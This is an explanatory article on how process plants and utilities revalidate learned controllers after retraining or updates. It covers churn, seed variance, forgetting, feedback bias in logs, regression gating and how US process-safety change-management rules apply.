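# Revalidating learned controllers in process plants and utilities after retraining or an update

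## What changes when a learned controller that already runs a plant is updated?

Process plants and utilities, such as refineries, chemical works, power stations and waterworks, run on layers of automatic control. The lowest layer holds individual temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at target values called setpoints. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that PID controllers handle most of this control. A PID controller is a feedback loop that corrects a valve according to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. These loops, the alarms, and the interlocks that stop equipment at a hard limit make up the base-layer control. The setpoints come from above this layer. In many plants, operators and engineers still choose them by hand. Other plants give part of that job to a learned controller, whose behaviour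 comes from training on plant or simulator data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

A heating network in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt is a small example of this arrangement. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy (a trained mapping from measurements to actions) that controls two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes it decides which of them should run and at which preset level. The policy was trained in a simulation by reinforcement learning, i.e. trial and error against a numerical reward. Its decisions override the fixed rules on the plant's programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that still handles pumps, valves and low-level temperature control. If the temperature in the middle of the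 buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C in production mode, the fixed rules take over until it returns to that range.

Imubit, a software vendor that reports over 100 such controllers in closed loop, describes the same layering for refineries and cement works in *How closed-loop AI works in process manufacturing*. The existing control and safety systems stay, and the learned layer sets the targets they hold. A controller in this position has closed-loop authority, meaning it writes setpoints or valve positions without an operator confirming each one. The layers beneath it can stop a dangerous excursion but cannot correct a poor setpoint, so the controller can waste steam or spoil product for weeks without causing a trip.

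### The first rollout

Because of this, a new learned controller usually gains control of a plant in stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical path: tests on scenarios kept out of training, stress tests in a simulator, replay through a digital twin (a simulation matched to one particular plant), shadow mode, a limited live deployment, and full deployment only after the team has tested monitoring and rollback. In shadow mode, the controller computes actions from live data but does not send them to the plant. Process plants often add an advisory mode, in which the controller recommends actions and an operator decides whether to enter them. Imubit combines shadow and advisory modes into one stage. They are worth keeping separate because the controller influences the plant whenever an operator accepts a recommendation, which cannot happen in shadow mode.

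CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies abroad, likewise recommends testing on dedicated infrastructure first, then on realistic non-production systems with real control hardware in the loop, and only then on the live plant. It also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, so giving a learned controller closed-loop authority is already among the bolder uses the agencies have in mind.

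### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Most policies stop learning once they are deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this the train-then-fix paradigm, in which engineers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it once performance falls below an acceptable level. Over the years, performance follows a sawtooth pattern.

Some controllers keep learning while they run a plant. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLTune starts from a year or two of a waterworks' historical data and keeps adapting as it adjusts chemical dosing, pumps and blowers, and operators can always take manual control. *From Research to Reality*, from the Alberta machine learning institute Amii, reports that RLCore's technology is active at three water and wastewater sites.

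Behdin and colleagues think continual learning should be the norm wherever a deployed system still receives a usable reward signal. The obvious objection is that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before it goes live. They reply that conditions change anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. That is fair, but it does not tell a plant how to approve a controller whose parameters will keep changing. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and fallback policies, and would treat saved models as evolving instead of versioned. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) notes that safe-learning methods generally assume a fixed environment and that little work covers safety under continual learning.

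Revalidation is the testing and review used to decide whether a changed version of a controller may take over closed-loop control. The version must stay unchanged while it is tested, so revalidation applies mainly to frozen models that a plant replaces at intervals. The version now in control is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate.

### What each kind of update alters

In an invented example, a chemical plant separates two solvents in a distillation column, a type of unit that a learned controller has run at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. Version A of the plant's learned controller has run the column in closed loop for two years. Every minute it reads thirty tags (named measurements in the control system) and sets the flow of reflux, which returns condensed product to the top of the column, and the flow of steam to the reboiler, which boils the liquid at the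 bottom. PID loops hold both flows, and an interlock cuts the steam at high pressure. During a shutdown the plant replaces its fouled reboiler. The column restarts with version A in control, and eight weeks later the engineers train version B on the new logs. Version B has the same inputs, network shape and training settings as version A and differs only in its learned parameters.

A learned controller's parameters are the weights and biases that training adjusts. Engineers or a search program set its hyperparameters before training starts. These include the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the discount factor (how much future results count relative to immediate ones) and the penalty weights (how heavily a fault such as impure product counts in the training score).

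| Update | What it alters | What it can leave alone | On the invented column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, newer data | Parameters | Hyperparameters, objective, inputs | Version B |
| Different dataset | The range of situations in training, and so the parameters | Hyperparameters, objective, inputs | Engineers add simulated start-ups to the logs |
| Changed hyperparameters | How training searches, or what it trades off | Data, inputs | A lower learning rate, or double the penalty for impure product |
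| New objective or limit | What counts as good, or as permitted | Data, inputs | Least steam instead of most product; a lower pressure ceiling |
| New architecture | The form of the function from readings to moves | Data, objective | A network with memory of past readings replaces one without |
| Changed sensors or tags | The meaning, range or delay of the incoming numbers | Possibly every parameter | A new analyser reports after two minutes instead of ten |
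| Plant changes, model does not | The response of the process to the same moves | The whole model | Version A after the reboiler replacement |

The rows of the table overlap. A penalty weight is formally a hyperparameter, but changing it has much the same effect as changing the objective. In the Darmstadt network, the reward adds operating costs to weighted penalties for temperature deviations, switching units on and short running times. Doubling the switching penalty favours a controller that starts its engines less often, at the expense of higher fuel or electricity costs. The learning rate, by contrast, does not express a preference about how the plant should run. Engineers change it to make training converge, and can hardly predict which behaviour will change.

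Limits on a controller's actions can also be set outside the network. Lademann and colleagues describe a mask that blocks any action that would stop a heat and power unit before it has run for three hours. Editing that mask changes what the controller does, even though the network's weights stay the same.

One update may also fall under several rows. According to the Darmstadt paper, retraining after a plant change generally includes a new hyperparameter search, so an update logged in the plant's records as "retrained on new data" may also have changed the training settings.

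### Why plants retrain

Heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose activity, feed quality changes, and half the equipment that a model learned from can be replaced during a shutdown. Lademann and colleagues write that changes in energy systems range from gradual loss of efficiency to major modifications, such as added components or a new pricing model. Gradual change is usually called drift.

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model*, distinguish data drift, a shift in the distribution of the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. On the invented column, a feed richer in one solvent would be data drift. The new reboiler, which delivers more heat for the same steam, causes abrupt concept drift.

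One paper describes a network at a 660 MW thermal power plant that was trained on January data to predict the pressure drop across an air preheater. The rule was to retrain it when its average daily error exceeded twice the original test error three times in succession, which happened between 7 and 10 April. The paper attributes this partly to a change in the data interval, from ten minutes in January to eight in April, which would not show on a drawing of the plant. The update kept the architecture and tuned only the learning rate. The network only monitored equipment, so its failure produced a bad prediction without affecting control of the plant. Other developers retrain on a schedule; appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a controller whose plant model receives updates at regular intervals.

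### One update from trigger to new setpoints

*Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) follows the whole sequence in unusual detail. The process separates carbon dioxide from methane using a bed of solid sorbent, which holds the carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. The methane leaves as product, with a required purity of 90%. A network predicts purity, recovery, productivity and energy use from the feed flow and five operating settings. The network is not a policy, because a separate optimiser searches its predictions for the best settings. The plant is a detailed simulation without measurement noise.

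Keeping prediction separate from choice makes it possible to change the objective without retraining. The optimiser was given five different objectives in a row with no retraining, and the predicted purities and recoveries stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the simulated plant's values. In a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the objective shapes the weights through the reward, so a new objective normally requires new training.

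Next they raised the share of carbon dioxide in the feed from 40% to 50%. Feed composition is not one of the network's inputs, so the predicted purity stayed at 92.3% while the actual purity fell to 77%, and rerunning the optimiser would have returned the same settings. This is a numerical example of the case in the last row of the table.

Retraining starts when the accumulated shortfall

$$I(n)=\sum_{i=n_0}^{n}\max\left(0,\frac{r-y(i)}{r}\right)$$

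reaches a threshold. Here $y(i)$ is the purity in cycle $i$, $r$ is the purity that the plant settled at after the last optimisation, and $n_0$ skips the first cycles. Good cycles do not offset bad ones. The threshold of 0.20 corresponds to 20 cycles at 1% below the reference, or 40 at half a percent. When the sorbent aged slowly, the trigger fired with purity still at 91.8%, about 65 cycles before the product would have gone out of specification. After the sudden feed change it was late. Purity broke the limit within two cycles, and retraining began only after 21, because the rule ignored the first 15 cycles and then required five in a row above the threshold.

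Rebello and colleagues collected new data by simulating 45 random combinations of settings, each within 40% of the current ones, and running each until the column settled, which happened in 43 of them. In a real plant, each run would be an experiment on live product. At about 13 minutes a cycle and 16 to 20 cycles to settle, the 45 runs would take roughly a week, and no crew could return the column to the same starting state before each one, as was done in the simulation.

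Training then resumed from the existing weights at a learning rate of 0.0002, less than half the original 0.00049. The stated aim was to shift the network towards the new condition, not to identify the process again. The first training had used 6,029 points, and large weight changes based on a few dozen points could undo much of that fit.

Of the 43 samples, 11 were held out for validation. On those 11, the update cut the average error in purity from 9.3 points to 0.9. The new settings brought the plant to 90.3% purity, against a prediction of 92.2%. The optimiser's two-point safety margin only just covered that error and kept the product within specification. All 11 validation samples came from the new feed, so they don't show how the updated network would perform if the old feed came back.

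The ageing case shows how much the choice of data can affect the result of an update. As the sorbent declined towards half its original capacity, the study compared two sets of samples, one spread over the remaining decline and one taken entirely at the end point, which was assumed to be known. The first led to a final purity of 88.6%, below the limit, even though the optimiser had a wider safety margin of 4.27 points. The second led to 92.6%. Their validation errors for purity were similar, at 0.57 and 0.51 points, because each network was tested on held-out samples from the same conditions as its training samples. An update record that said only "fine-tuned on about forty local samples" would not distinguish the two updates.

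### Three routes to approval

On the invented column, version B now exists and somebody has to decide what it must pass before it replaces version A.

The plant can repeat the staged rollout, from simulator through shadow and advisory mode to closed-loop authority inside narrow limits. The reason to do so is that all the evidence from the first rollout concerns version A. Version B has different learned parameters, and nobody can tell from them where the two versions will act differently.

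The plant's owner can instead treat the update as routine maintenance, like retuning a PID loop. Imubit lists retraining under continuous optimisation, after the go-live, and CISA advises owners to update and validate models regularly. Base-layer control remains in place beneath the learned controller, and each week of testing keeps version A running a column it was not trained on for another week.

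The remaining option is to use regression tests to decide whether to accept an update. A regression is a situation that the incumbent controller handled and the candidate update does not. The tests run every candidate on the same fixed set of situations to find regressions, and a candidate is accepted only if it meets a pass rule set in advance, called a gate. This takes far less time than a new rollout, compares both versions on identical situations, and makes it harder to relax the standard to meet a production deadline.

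## How can retraining break behaviour that already worked?

Version B of the invented column's controller learned from eight weeks of data on the new reboiler, so it has a good chance of running the column better than version A on an ordinary day. The risk is in start-ups, upsets and unusual feeds. Version A handled these for two years, but version B's training does not ensure that it will too. Retraining can break such behaviour in at least five ways, each with its own remedy.

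### Shared weights

Retraining a neural network for one situation can change its actions in others because it computes every action from the same weights, unlike a lookup table, which stores each action separately. A simple controller might have the output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with inputs (1, 1) in normal running and (1, 0) at start-up. If its output in normal running is one unit too low, a training step with learning rate 0.1 changes each weight by 0.1 × error × input, so both weights rise by 0.1. This raises the output in normal running by 0.2, as intended, but also raises the output at start-up by 0.1, even though the step used no start-up data.

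Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call this side effect churn: the change in a network's output, after an update, for inputs outside the batch of data behind that update. For a policy $\pi$ with weights $\phi$, the change at an outside state $\bar s$ after a step on state $s$ is approximately

$$\pi_{\phi'}(\bar s)-\pi_{\phi}(\bar s)\approx\alpha\,\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(\bar s)^{\top}\,\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

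Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the last factor is the push that training gives to the action at $s$. The product of the two gradients measures how much the two states rely on the same weights. It is zero in a lookup table. In the toy controller, it is 1 between start-up and normal running and 2 between normal running and itself, so the start-up action moved half as far as the normal-running action.

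Sharing weights across situations also lets a network act sensibly in states that don't appear in any log, so engineers can't simply remove the sharing. They also can't tell from a plant drawing which situations share weights, since two that look quite different to an operator may depend on nearly the same ones.

### Another seed, another controller

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, the order of the data and often the exploratory actions. A seed fixes the sequence of these numbers. *GzDRL* (2026) compares five training runs that shared a seed with five that used different seeds, all on a simulated hovering task. The runs that shared a seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint. Those with different seeds had no checkpoints in common, and their final scores had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. A recorded seed therefore helps engineers reproduce the original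 controller, but it does not ensure that a retrained version will behave like the original, because new data change the course of training from the first batch onwards.

Changing only the random seed can substantially change the result of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, with identical settings but a different random seed each time, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Someone who had also changed a setting between the groups would have attributed the difference to that setting.

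The problem also affects models that only predict. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. In another experiment, two models for diagnosing eye disease had nearly the same calibration on four camera types seen in training but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Similarly,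 when a plant installs a new analyser, held-out data from the old logs cannot show which of two candidate models will work well with it.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports the same in control. The study ran two algorithms on 18 simulated tasks with ten seeds each. Returns were high, but policies from different seeds chose very different actions. In one running task, one policy set off with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. Two controllers on the column could likewise reach the same purity with the same amount of steam, one through frequent small valve movements and the other through rare large ones. The valves would then wear differently.

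Hussing and colleagues also offer a remedy, which keeps the policy's choice of action more random wherever two value estimates, trained side by side, still differ. This cut the divergence between seeds by about two orders of magnitude. A moderate setting slowed learning but did not reduce final performance. The strictest setting reduced the return by about 5% with one algorithm and by over 10% with the other.

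Some studies find less variation. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small in four simulated environments, with averages between 0.0025 and 0.0043 for a success rate measured from 0 to 1. This is a standard deviation of five to seven percentage points, which is small for comparing algorithms but perhaps not for a plant that runs a controller trained from only one seed.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested four types of policy on a physical robot arm and found no detectable effect of the random seed in two of them. For a third type, two policies trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds scored 6 and 0 out of 10, and the worse one scored 0 again when retested. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had scored 6 scored 3 and the other scored 7, but the policy that scored 7 scored only 2 when retested six days later. Across twelve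 retests of unchanged policies, the two scores differed by an average of 2 out of 10. Cowling calculates that two sets of ten trials must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A plant that tests a retrained controller with ten runs would therefore miss most regressions and might also see some that aren't there.

An overall average can hide the changes that matter most. In *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026), a controller learned to bow a simulated string and was scored on the share of time the string vibrated properly. Averaged over ten starting conditions, the scores of five retrained versions differed by only 1.3 points. In a larger set of twenty seeds, scores on individual conditions had a typical standard deviation of 10.3 points. If a plant controller behaved similarly, two versions could have almost the same monthly average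 even though one had become much worse at handling a particular kind of upset.

### Near-ties and policy churn

Some learned controllers estimate a value for each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose version A estimates 10.0 for holding the steam flow steady and 9.9 for cutting it, so it holds. After retraining, the estimates are 9.95 and 10.02, and the controller cuts the steam. Both estimates changed by less than 1.3%, and both may now be more accurate. An engineer who compared the average error of the value estimates would see nothing unusual.

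In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of states in which a single training update changed an agent's preferred action. For two standard agents learning to play Atari games, the share was about 9% and 6%. The first agent's updates used just 32 recorded moves each. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the share was still around 5%. Schaul and colleagues also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

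Over the ten million updates of a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Most of these changes reverse one another, but the controller engineers end up with still depends on exactly when they stop training. Stopping one update later would have given them a controller that acts differently in 5–10% of states.

To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time. Churn stayed high when they froze the distribution of the training data, and also when they replaced the moving learning targets with plain recorded returns. It fell when they used a method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest, and it fell sharply when only a linear layer kept learning. Their explanation is that churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect every state.

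Many of the flips do no harm. Games often have several equally good moves, and the agents kept playing well throughout. A flip between actions of equal value is riskier in a plant, because the score may leave out effects on the equipment. In the Darmstadt heating network, for example, two choices with nearly equal cost can differ in which machine has to start.

The Atari figures do not transfer directly to a controller that outputs a continuous valve position, because it has no ranking of actions for an update to reverse. Schaul and colleagues found only preliminary signs of high churn in such agents, and little churn in a simple digit classifier. Tang and Berseth, who studied continuous control, argue that churn in the value estimates changes the direction in which training pushes the policy, and that the altered policy then changes the values learned next, so the two kinds of churn build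 on each other. They report less churn and better learning when each update is penalised for changing the network's output on a separate batch of data. This penalty compares each update with the one before, so to hold version B close to version A, engineers would have to compare it with version A itself.

### Forgetting what the new data leave out

Eight weeks of data at one row a minute gives about 80,000 rows. If the column loses cooling water twice a year at random times, the chance that eight weeks contain no such event is nearly three in four. If one occurs and lasts two hours, it contributes 120 rows, or 0.15% of the data.

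How retraining breaks a behaviour depends on where training begins. A warm start continues from version A's weights, which already produce the response to lost cooling water. Thousands of training steps on normal data can then overwrite that response, because it shares weights with normal operation. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A fresh start begins from random weights, so the controller never learns the response unless it can do so from something else in the data.

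In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), controllers that learned one task after another by plain fine-tuning had forgetting scores of 0.38 and 0.34 on two sequences of tasks, where zero means no loss of earlier performance. Training from scratch scored zero because a new network has no earlier skill to lose. Fine-tuning did better on forward transfer, the benefit that earlier training brings to a new task, scoring 0.22 and 0.10 against zero for training from scratch.

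The direct remedy is to put the missing situations back into the new training data, either by adding old upset records or by simulating the upsets. Old records are imperfect here because they show how the column responded with the old reboiler.

If the old data are gone, engineers can use the old controller instead. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that interpret images. Training starts from the latest weights, keeps a frozen copy of them as an anchor, and rewards the model for staying close to the copy's behaviour. On the column, the anchor would be version A. But the engineers are retraining because some of version A's behaviour no longer suits the plant, and an anchor preserves that behaviour too.

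### Logs recorded under feedback

Logs that omit rare events have an obvious gap. Even logs of the most ordinary operation can be misleading, because a controller was reacting to the process while the data was recorded.

Let $y$ be the deviation of the column temperature from its target and $u$ the deviation of the steam flow from its usual value. More steam warms the column by a gain $g$, and a disturbance $d$, such as a change in the feed, also acts on the temperature:

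$$y = g\,u + d$$

The controller cuts steam when the column is hot:

$$u = -k\,y$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $y = d/(1+gk)$ and $u = -kd/(1+gk)$. Every logged point therefore lies on the line $y=-u/k$. An engineer who estimates the effect of steam by regressing $y$ on $u$ gets

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(u)} = -\frac{1}{k}$$

whatever the value of $g$. With $g=2$ and $k=0.5$ the estimate is −2. The true effect is +2, so even the sign is wrong.

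The regression has recovered the inverse of the controller's rule. Steam was low whenever the column was hot because the controller had cut it, so a controller built on this model would cut the steam to warm a cold column. The usual checks would not detect the error, since the line fits every logged point exactly and would fit held-out rows from the same logs just as well. More data of the same kind or a larger network would not correct it.

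Control engineers study this problem under the name closed-loop identification. The standard repair is a test signal $r$ added to the controller's output, so that $u=-ky+r$, with $r$ independent of the disturbances. A common choice is a pseudo-random binary sequence, which switches the steam between two small offsets at irregular times. The way the engineer then analyses the data also matters. Ordinary regression of $y$ on $u$ now gives

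$$\frac{g\,\sigma_r^2-k\,\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_r^2+k^2\sigma_d^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the variances of the test signal and the disturbance. In the example with $g=2$ and $k=0.5$:

| Test-signal variance as a multiple of disturbance variance | Estimated effect of steam (true value 2) | Temperature variance as a multiple of its value without a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 1 |
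| 0.01 | −1.85 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 41 |

Getting close to the true $g$ this way would require a test signal $r$ that moves the column far more than its disturbances do. A better method uses the engineer's knowledge of $r$. Because $r$ is independent of $d$, the ratio $\operatorname{Cov}(r,y)/\operatorname{Cov}(r,u)$ equals $g$ for a test signal of any size, though a smaller signal takes longer to give a precise estimate. If the signal's variance is 0.01 times the disturbance's, the standard error after $N$ independent samples is $20/\sqrt{N}$, so 10,000 samples give 2 ± 0.2. Collecting them at one a minute takes about a week, and longer in practice because disturbances on a real column persist from one minute to the next.

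Real logs are rarely as bad as the static example. There is a delay between a steam move and the temperatures it responds to, and a dynamic model can use this delay if it also describes the disturbances correctly. Operators' setpoint changes also work like a test signal, as long as they aren't made in response to the same disturbances. The bias may get worse once a learned controller takes over from people. A frozen policy without added randomness always makes the same move for the same readings, so the logs used to train the next version contain no comparison with any other move.

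The risk of this bias depends on where the training data come from. The Darmstadt policy trained in a simulation, where it could try any action, so the bias could enter only if engineers had fitted the simulation to feedback data. RLTune starts from a waterworks' historical records, so it depends more on what the operators happened to try. Rebello and colleagues avoided the problem in their gas-separation study by choosing the settings for their new data at random.

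### Accepted, rejected and forced updates on a robot

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare updates that passed a check with updates that skipped it. Its robot arm has a learned policy that turns camera images into movements. A language model decides when to call the policy and when to use scripted motions, and keeps written notes on what has worked. The system saves the parts of its work that succeeded, and another language model decides when there is enough material and enough need to fine-tune the policy.

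A new candidate is then tested on the robot's next attempts at the task, up to 25 in simulation and 10 on the real arm, with the incumbent as a fallback. The candidate takes over only if it meets three conditions. Its overall success rate can be at most ten percentage points below the incumbent's recent rate. The same margin applies to each skill gained in earlier updates, provided there are enough attempts to judge. A language-model reviewer must also confirm that the candidate has learned the skills it was trained for. Each candidate starts from the original pretrained weights, so it could lose something an earlier update added.

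Zhang and colleagues ran three tasks on the real arm, with 50 learning trials and 20 test trials per task, and compared the system with an otherwise identical one whose policy never changed.

| Real task | What happened to the update | Successes with the frozen policy | Successes with the updating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | Trained, then rejected | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Lidded pot | Trained and adopted | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
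| Mustard and carrots | System chose not to train | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The adopted update accounts for the headline result, a 70% success rate, double the 35% of the parallel system with the frozen policy. This compares two systems, not one robot before and after the update. For the third task, Zhang and colleagues also forced an update as a diagnostic and deployed it without the check. Success was 20%, half of what either system achieved without the forced update.

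These are small numbers. By Fisher's exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large is about 0.06 for 14 against 7 successes and about 0.30 for 8 against 4. Each result also came from only one training run, and Cowling's arm showed how much results can change with a second seed. The forced update is an example of what an unchecked candidate may do, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

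The simulated part is larger, with ten tasks and 50 test trials on each. The check rejected 5 of 12 candidates. Average success was 73.8% with the checked updates, 64.8% with the frozen policy and 65.8% for a system that retrained every 30 trials and deployed each result without checking it. On one task, returning a misplaced object, the unchecked system reached 50% against 92% for the frozen policy. On another, sorting recycling, the unchecked system did best of the three.

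More than half of the nine-point gain over the frozen policy comes from a single block-sorting task, where the frozen system's score fell to 6%. Without that task, the gain is four points. Some apparent regressions also passed the check. On two tasks that the original policy could already do alone, the system adopted an update and then scored 72% and 76% in the final test, compared with 90% on both for the frozen system. The two systems' notes had also diverged by then, so the new weights may not be the only cause. Still, the check tested only skills from earlier updates individually. Skills that came with the original policy were protected only by the overall success rate, with its ten-point allowance.

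### Small steps, and the cost of standing still

Keeping the existing controller can also be risky, because conditions around it can change. The robot policy collapsed on the block-sorting task with its weights frozen, while the notes around it kept changing. In the gas-separation study, a change of feed that the unchanged model could not detect pushed the product out of specification. Version A faces a similar risk on the column, since most of its record comes from running with the old reboiler.

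Engineers can limit how much an update changes a controller. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on a simulated 7.08 m³ stirred-tank reactor, then fine-tuned it on a 6.90 m³ one to represent the mismatch between a model and a real plant. Fine-tuning gave better and steadier economic results on the second reactor than training from scratch. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned controller on the first reactor.

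Their training method, proximal policy optimisation, also keeps single steps small. It compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding the change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The limit applies to each step separately, so ten steps that each raise a probability by 20% multiply it by about six. It also acts only on the states in the current batch. Tang and Berseth list violations of this limit among the consequences of churn, since the policy can move further in states outside the batch.

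Repeated warm starts also seem to reduce a network's ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes networks that trained through a series of changing conditions until only a tiny fraction of their units responded to any input and the networks could hardly learn. A different type of unit eased this problem but did not stop new learning from interfering with old. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same loss in another family of methods. Several published remedies failed there, and some did worse than no remedy, but a group of methods that Juliani and Ash call regenerative helped consistently. A plant that fine-tunes its controller after every shutdown may therefore eventually have to train a candidate from random weights, and that candidate will share only the training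 recipe and whatever old data the engineers kept with the incumbent.

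## Do plant change-management rules count retraining as a change?

Hazardous plants usually have a formal procedure, called management of change, for reviewing a modification before anyone makes it. If this procedure covers retraining, engineers must explain the retrained controller and get it approved before it goes into service. Otherwise they can install it as routine maintenance. In the United States, whether retraining is covered depends largely on a few lines that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote in the early 1990s, decades before the EU AI Act and other rules aimed at learned models.

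### What the US process safety rule requires

The rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, and eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives its current text. It covers any process that holds a listed hazardous chemical at or above a set quantity, or that holds 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas, or of liquid with a flashpoint below 37.8 °C, at one location. Connected vessels count as one process, so if the invented column separates acetone from toluene, the rule applies once the column and its connected vessels together hold five or six cubic metres of liquid.

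The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before any change, these procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, changes to operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. For version B, the technical basis is why the engineers retrained the controller and on which data. The effect on safety could include bringing the column closer to its pressure interlock. The employer must also inform and train the affected operators before that part of the process starts up.

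An appendix of non-binding guidance adds that temporary changes need the same review and a time limit. A two-week closed-loop trial of version B would therefore need its own approval and an end date.

The rule also requires a pre-startup safety review, but a modified plant needs one only when the modification changes the process safety information, a file of chemical data, safe operating limits, piping and instrument diagrams, safety systems and similar facts. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, procedures are in place and operators have been trained. The rule doesn't require the file to include anything like a controller's weights, so version B would normally not trigger this review. A new analyser might, because it appears on the instrument diagram.

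### Is version B a replacement in kind?

Management of change does not apply to a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?* points out that neither OSHA nor the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has a parallel rule, defined "change", so plants have to work out what counts as a change from the definition of what doesn't. Plants do need some exemption. The insurer AXA XL warns in its guideline that a change procedure would soon break down if it had to handle every maintenance job in a large facility.

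Version B could reasonably qualify as a replacement in kind. Suppose version A's specification lists its thirty tags, two outputs, one-minute cycle, the highest and lowest flows it may request, and the purity it has to hold. Version B has the same tags, outputs, cycle and limits, and it holds the purity in simulation. The PID loops and the interlock are also unchanged. A technician can replace a worn control valve with one of the same materials and ratings without a review, even though the new valve has slightly different friction. The network's weights could be seen as a similar detail, too fine to include in the specification.

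This comparison is weak because a valve's specification fixes nearly everything about the valve that matters to the process, while the controller's specification does not fix how much steam it requests for a given set of readings. Two valves of the same type and size pass almost the same flow at the same opening and pressure drop. A network with random weights would satisfy every item on the controller's list except the purity requirement. Both versions of the controller could meet that requirement on ordinary days and still act differently when the cooling water fails. Engineers can check purity only in the situations they test, so they would have to test version B thoroughly before saying that it met the specification. A plant that used the exemption to avoid this testing would be assuming that version B meets the specification.

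The text supports this second argument better. The appendix lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, next to changes in alarms and interlocks. An engineer who raises an alarm limit changes only a number, and the appendix counts that as a change. Retraining also changes only numbers, but they determine almost everything a learned controller does. This supports treating retraining as a change, even if one could object that nobody revised a program because the code that runs the network is the same.

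The appendix isn't binding, however, and its examples are of changes other than replacements in kind, so some software work can still be exempt, such as reinstalling version A from a backup after a server failure. The appendix also leaves operators free to adjust the process within established limits. By the same logic, a learned controller's individual moves within those limits need no review, but replacing the controller does.

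The table applies this reading to the column.

| Event on the column | Replacement in kind? | Pre-startup safety review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers reinstall version A from a backup | Yes | No |
| A new reboiler of the same design replaces the fouled one | Yes, on the usual reading | No |
| Version B replaces version A | No | Normally no |
| Engineers retrain the controller for a lower pressure ceiling | No | Only if the documented safe limits also change |
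| A faster analyser of a different type replaces the old one | No | Yes, if the instrument diagram or other safety information changes |

The second row shows a weakness in the exemption. The new reboiler needs no review if it matches the old design, but it changed the process that version A had learned to control. AXA XL notes that judging a replacement requires knowing "unstated but related factors" as well as the design specification. A controller trained on a fouled reboiler is such a factor, but a maintenance planner is unlikely to think of it unless the screening form includes a question about whether any learned controller depends on the equipment.

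A wrong classification may also leave little record. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (2006) confirmed that the management-of-change paragraph does not require an employer to keep records showing that a replacement was in kind. The employer must still keep its information on process equipment current, including replacement parts. An inspector might therefore learn that the plant had installed version B but find no record of why nobody had reviewed it.

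### A review is not a test

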